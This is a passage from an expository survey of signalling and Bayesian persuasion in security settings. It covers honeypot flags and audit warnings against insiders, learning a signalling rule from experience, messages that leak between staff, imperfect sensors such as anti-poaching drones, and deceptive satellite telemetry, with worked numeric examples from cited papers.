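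On the network, the defender could move all 60 flags to real servers. The insider would then avoid those 60 and enter the other 40 nodes, including all 30 honeypots. If each node he avoids is worth 1 to her and each real server he enters is worth 0, whether she would want this depends on how much a visit to a honeypot is worth to her.

| Value of a visit to a honeypot | Payoff with flags as promised | Payoff with flags moved |
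|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (some useful intelligence) | 60 | 75 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| −0.5 (a wasted investigation) | 60 | 45 |

In the last row the rule is credible because the defender and the insider both want the flags on the honeypots. It is also credible in the middle row, but only because the defender is indifferent to which servers carry the flags. Lin and Liu prove that a sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action never gains by rearranging messages. In the first row no flags can influence the insider, because a flag would have to be on honeypots at least half the time to deter him, and the defender would then gain by moving some flags from honeypots to unflagged real servers.

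Audit warnings fail the same test. In the first audit example, the auditor warned on 60 of 100 attempts, including all 20 that she would audit, and her payoff was −40, counting each catch as 1 and each miss as −1. If she instead gave all 60 warnings on accesses she would not audit, the other 40 attempts would go ahead, she would catch 20 of them, and her payoff would rise to 0. An insider who only counted warnings would not notice the change. To keep her honest, staff need a record of how often audits follow warnings.

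*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) finds a similar condition for reputations. Receivers who see a player's past actions, but not her private information, can learn how often she takes each action but not what information leads her to take it. She can still secure her commitment payoff if receivers can statistically distinguish the possible kinds of committed player, and if her promised rule is the single best way to match actions to her information while keeping the same action frequencies. By that standard, a defender who dislikes wasted investigations could build a reputation for flagging honeypots, but a defender who doesn't care where the flags go has no such guarantee.

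### Learning the rule from experience

An insider who has never seen the rule may infer it from experience. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, model a receiver who counts how often each message has occurred with each state. In each round, the receiver sees a message, acts as if the past frequencies were the true probabilities, and then learns the state.

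The rule that works best against an informed insider does badly here because it puts his posterior exactly at his threshold. If half of all flags are false, a random sample of flagged nodes, however large, is about as likely to contain too few honeypots to deter him as it is to contain enough. The next table gives the expected number of nodes protected per 100 on a large network with 30 per cent honeypots, after the insider has learned which of 11 or 101 randomly chosen flagged nodes are honeypots.

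| Real servers flagged per 100 nodes | He knows the rule | 11 flagged nodes seen | 101 flagged nodes seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | 38 | 49 |
| 10 | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With 30 false flags, the defender does no better than with honest labels, even as she gains experience. She should flag about 10 real servers while she has little experience, and about 20 later.

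Probine and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss. If the sender's payoff lies between 0 and 1, then after k rounds the loss compared with a known rule is at most

Σ √(P(m)/k) × ν(μₘ)/d(μₘ), summing over the messages.

Here ν(μₘ) = √(Σ μₘ(ω)(1 − μₘ(ω))) measures how uncertain message m leaves the receiver, and d(μₘ) is the distance from his posterior to the nearest belief at which he would change his action. At the threshold, d is zero, so the formula gives no guarantee. With 20 real servers flagged, the bound is √(12/k), which falls to 0.1 after 1,200 rounds, compared with 120 rounds when 10 are flagged. The table shows that actual learning can be much faster than the bound implies.

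They also prove that some rules are slow to learn. In one family of problems with n equally likely states, any rule that would come within ε of the best payoff if the receiver knew it needs a number of rounds at least proportional to n/(ε²(ε + 1/n)) to come that close when he has to learn it. If ε is 1/n, this minimum is proportional to n⁴, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 16. The receiver has to learn a set of probabilities for each message. In a matching Stackelberg game, the follower learns only one set, and a number of rounds proportional to n³ log n is enough.

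Rules with fewer, more distinct messages are easier to learn. In a simulated city, a planner sends alerts to visitors who want to be near the centre but away from an incident. The rule designed for visitors with 100 rounds of experience relied on two main alerts, while the rule that assumes visitors already know it relied on four.

In the model, the receiver learns the state whatever he does, which is a generous assumption. A real insider who obeys a flag does not find out whether it was true, so he would have to rely on published figures or on colleagues who obey less often.

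### When insiders compare messages

Staff who talk to each other may learn more than the defender intended. Private flags protected 90 nodes against an attack that needed two insiders, but only 30 if the two compared notes. If they compare notes with probability q, private flags protect 90 − 60q nodes on average. A public flag always protects 60, so private flags are better only if q is below one half.

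Zabarnyi assumed that the sender knows who will see whose messages. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, drop that assumption and look for rules that people still want to obey after any k messages have leaked to each of them.

The weakness of the private flags is that both insiders see one on every honeypot. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by sometimes withholding a true flag, which they call subsampling. For example, in a network of 400 nodes with 120 honeypots, the defender tosses a separate coin for each insider at each honeypot to decide whether he sees a flag. On average, 30 honeypots are flagged to both insiders, 30 only to the first, 30 only to the second and 30 to neither. The defender also flags 30 real servers only to the first insider and another 30 only to the second. A node flagged to only one insider is then equally likely to be a honeypot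 or a real server, so both insiders stay out of it even after comparing flags.

This protects 150 of the 400 nodes whether or not they talk. The original private flags protect 120 after a leak, and a public flag would protect 240. With two people, nothing stays private if each tells the other, so a rule that must still work after any leak can do no better than a public one.

Subsampling is more useful in larger groups, where a few leaks do not reveal everything. In an example with three buyers, a seller's expected payoff from a bad product is about 0.9 if her private advertisements stay private. It falls to about 0.002 if the most sceptical buyer tells the others that he received no recommendation. With subsampling, the payoff is about 0.22 whether or not he tells them.

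How much a defender loses by guarding against leaks depends on how her payoff grows with the number of people who comply. If each additional person adds less than the last, as when an attack fails as soon as one conspirator drops out, guarding against k leaks can divide her payoff by a factor roughly proportional to k. If each adds more than the last, as when a single visitor could expose a decoy to everyone, the factor can grow like 2ᵏ. In some groups of this second kind, guarding against a number of leaks proportional to the logarithm of the group's size already leaves her no better off than with public messages. The losses can be much smaller if leaks are random and she only needs a good result on average.

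### Wrong thresholds and priors

The defender can also misjudge the insider's threshold. If it is even slightly above 0.5, the standard 60 flags protect nothing, so the defender needs a safety margin.

The defender can flag at most 30/t nodes if she wants to deter every insider with a threshold up to t. That gives 58 nodes for a threshold of 0.51, 54 for 0.55, 50 for 0.6 and 40 for 0.75. Suppose she thinks the insider's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. A rule tuned to 0.5 protects 60 nodes half the time, or 30 on average, whereas a rule tuned to 0.55 always protects 54.

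But the defender should not always plan for the most stubborn person. If 95 per cent of staff have a threshold of 0.5 and the rest have one of 0.9, a rule that deters everyone protects only 33 nodes, while one that ignores the stubborn minority protects 57 on average. The higher average may not justify the second rule, however, if the minority includes the data thief.

A mistaken prior has the same effect as a mistaken threshold. If the insider thinks that 25 nodes are honeypots instead of 30, his belief that a flagged node is a honeypot rises only to about 0.44 under the standard rule. To deter him, the defender can flag at most 23 real servers, which protects 53 nodes. Her rule then satisfies the obedience constraints for every prior from 0.25 to 0.3. Probine and colleagues cite earlier work that designs robust rules in this way.

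### Sensors that miss things

The examples so far have also assumed that the defender observes the state correctly. Suppose instead that a monitoring system detects only 40 per cent of improper accesses in time to stop them. The insider gains 1 if the system misses him and loses 1 if it detects him. If the system shows a warning only when it has detected him, he knows he is safe when he sees no warning, and 60 attempts in 100 succeed. The defender does better if the system also shows the warning on 40 of the 60 attempts it misses. Half of the warnings are then true, so the insider gives up when he sees one, and only 20 attempts succeed. This works because the defender knows whether the system detected him and he does not.

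*To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for drones that look for poachers at night and can switch on their lights as a warning. A drone may miss a poacher, and a poacher may not see the lights. The defender in the model can switch on the lights without detecting anyone, and can send rangers to places where the drone has reported nothing.

In simulations of random networks of 10 sites with one ranger and three drones, the share of poachers the drones missed was raised from zero to 90 per cent. The defender's payoff fell by 12 per cent if she planned for the misses and by 210 per cent if she ignored them. When she ignored them, poachers took advantage of her mistake, and the site they chose had a drone 68 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when she planned for misses. In a simulation of a real park, ignoring a miss rate of 30 per cent was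 worse than having no drones. Poachers' failure to see the drones' lights mattered less, reducing her payoff by 1 per cent if she planned for it and 18 per cent if she did not.

The defender does not need to know the miss rate exactly, since an error of 0.1 or 0.2 in her estimate typically changed her payoff by 5 or 6 per cent. The model leaves out false detections because people can check the video. Leaving them out is harder to justify for insider threats, since most of the hospital's alerts were false and there were too many to check.

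### Attackers with unknown aims

The defender may not know what the attacker wants. Sayin and Başar assume that she can list his possible aims but not say how likely each one is. She encodes the sensor readings to minimise the damage under the worst possible assignment of probabilities to those aims. That assignment does not always make the most damaging aim certain, because a code designed only against that aim could leave her exposed to another.

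The best robust code may add pure noise to the readings, which does not help a defender who knows the attacker's aim or the probability of each aim. The attacker is assumed to know the code, so a leak would not defeat the defence. But the guarantee covers only the aims the defender has listed.

### Hiding a defence that adapts

A defence that adjusts to its workload can be predictable, and an attacker who learns the pattern can strike when the defence is weak. *STARDIS* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on satellites, which have little spare computing power and scan for intruders when other tasks allow. The satellite reports its scanning status in telemetry that an attacker may intercept. STARDIS sets the scanning schedule and then uses a message rule to determine what the telemetry reports.

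A "credibility budget" C limits how misleading the reports can be. The average of −log μₘ(ω) must not exceed C, where μₘ(ω) is the probability the attacker assigns to the true state ω. The system also predicts the quality of the radio link, so that it can report truthfully when the attacker probably cannot receive the signal and save its budget for when he can.

In simulations with a budget of 0.2, this reduced the attacker's expected payoff by 13.1 per cent compared with deception that ignored the link, and by more than 35 per cent compared with telemetry that was always truthful.

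Full transparency is a weak baseline, though. The defender in STARDIS wants to minimise the attacker's best expected payoff, so their interests are exactly opposed. As in the earlier cases of this kind, her messages cannot lower his payoff on average, and without the budget she could do no better than stay silent. The budget in effect forces her to reveal something. With two equally likely states, she would need a budget of about 0.69 to stay silent. Because messages cannot lower the attacker's payoff on average, the paper's theorem that his expected payoff never rises over time can hold only when messages leave it unchanged.

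Messages are more useful if the defender cares about how often the attacker attacks. In one simulation, the attacker starts with a belief of 0.5 that a scan is active and attacks when his belief is below 0.55. Without messages, he would always attack. By Bayes plausibility, a message rule can raise his belief to 0.55 up to 91 per cent of the time (0.5/0.55), so that he attacks only in the other 9 per cent, when he is certain that no scan is running. The messages leave his expected payoff unchanged if his payoff from attacking falls linearly as his belief rises.

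These results assume an attacker who knows the prior and the message rule, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses his best response. Xiao and colleagues also assume that he can read the telemetry, citing weak or rarely changed encryption keys and past break-ins at ground stations. But the satellite's own operators also read the telemetry and need some way to learn the true settings. An insider among them could learn the settings the same way, so the misleading reports would not fool him.
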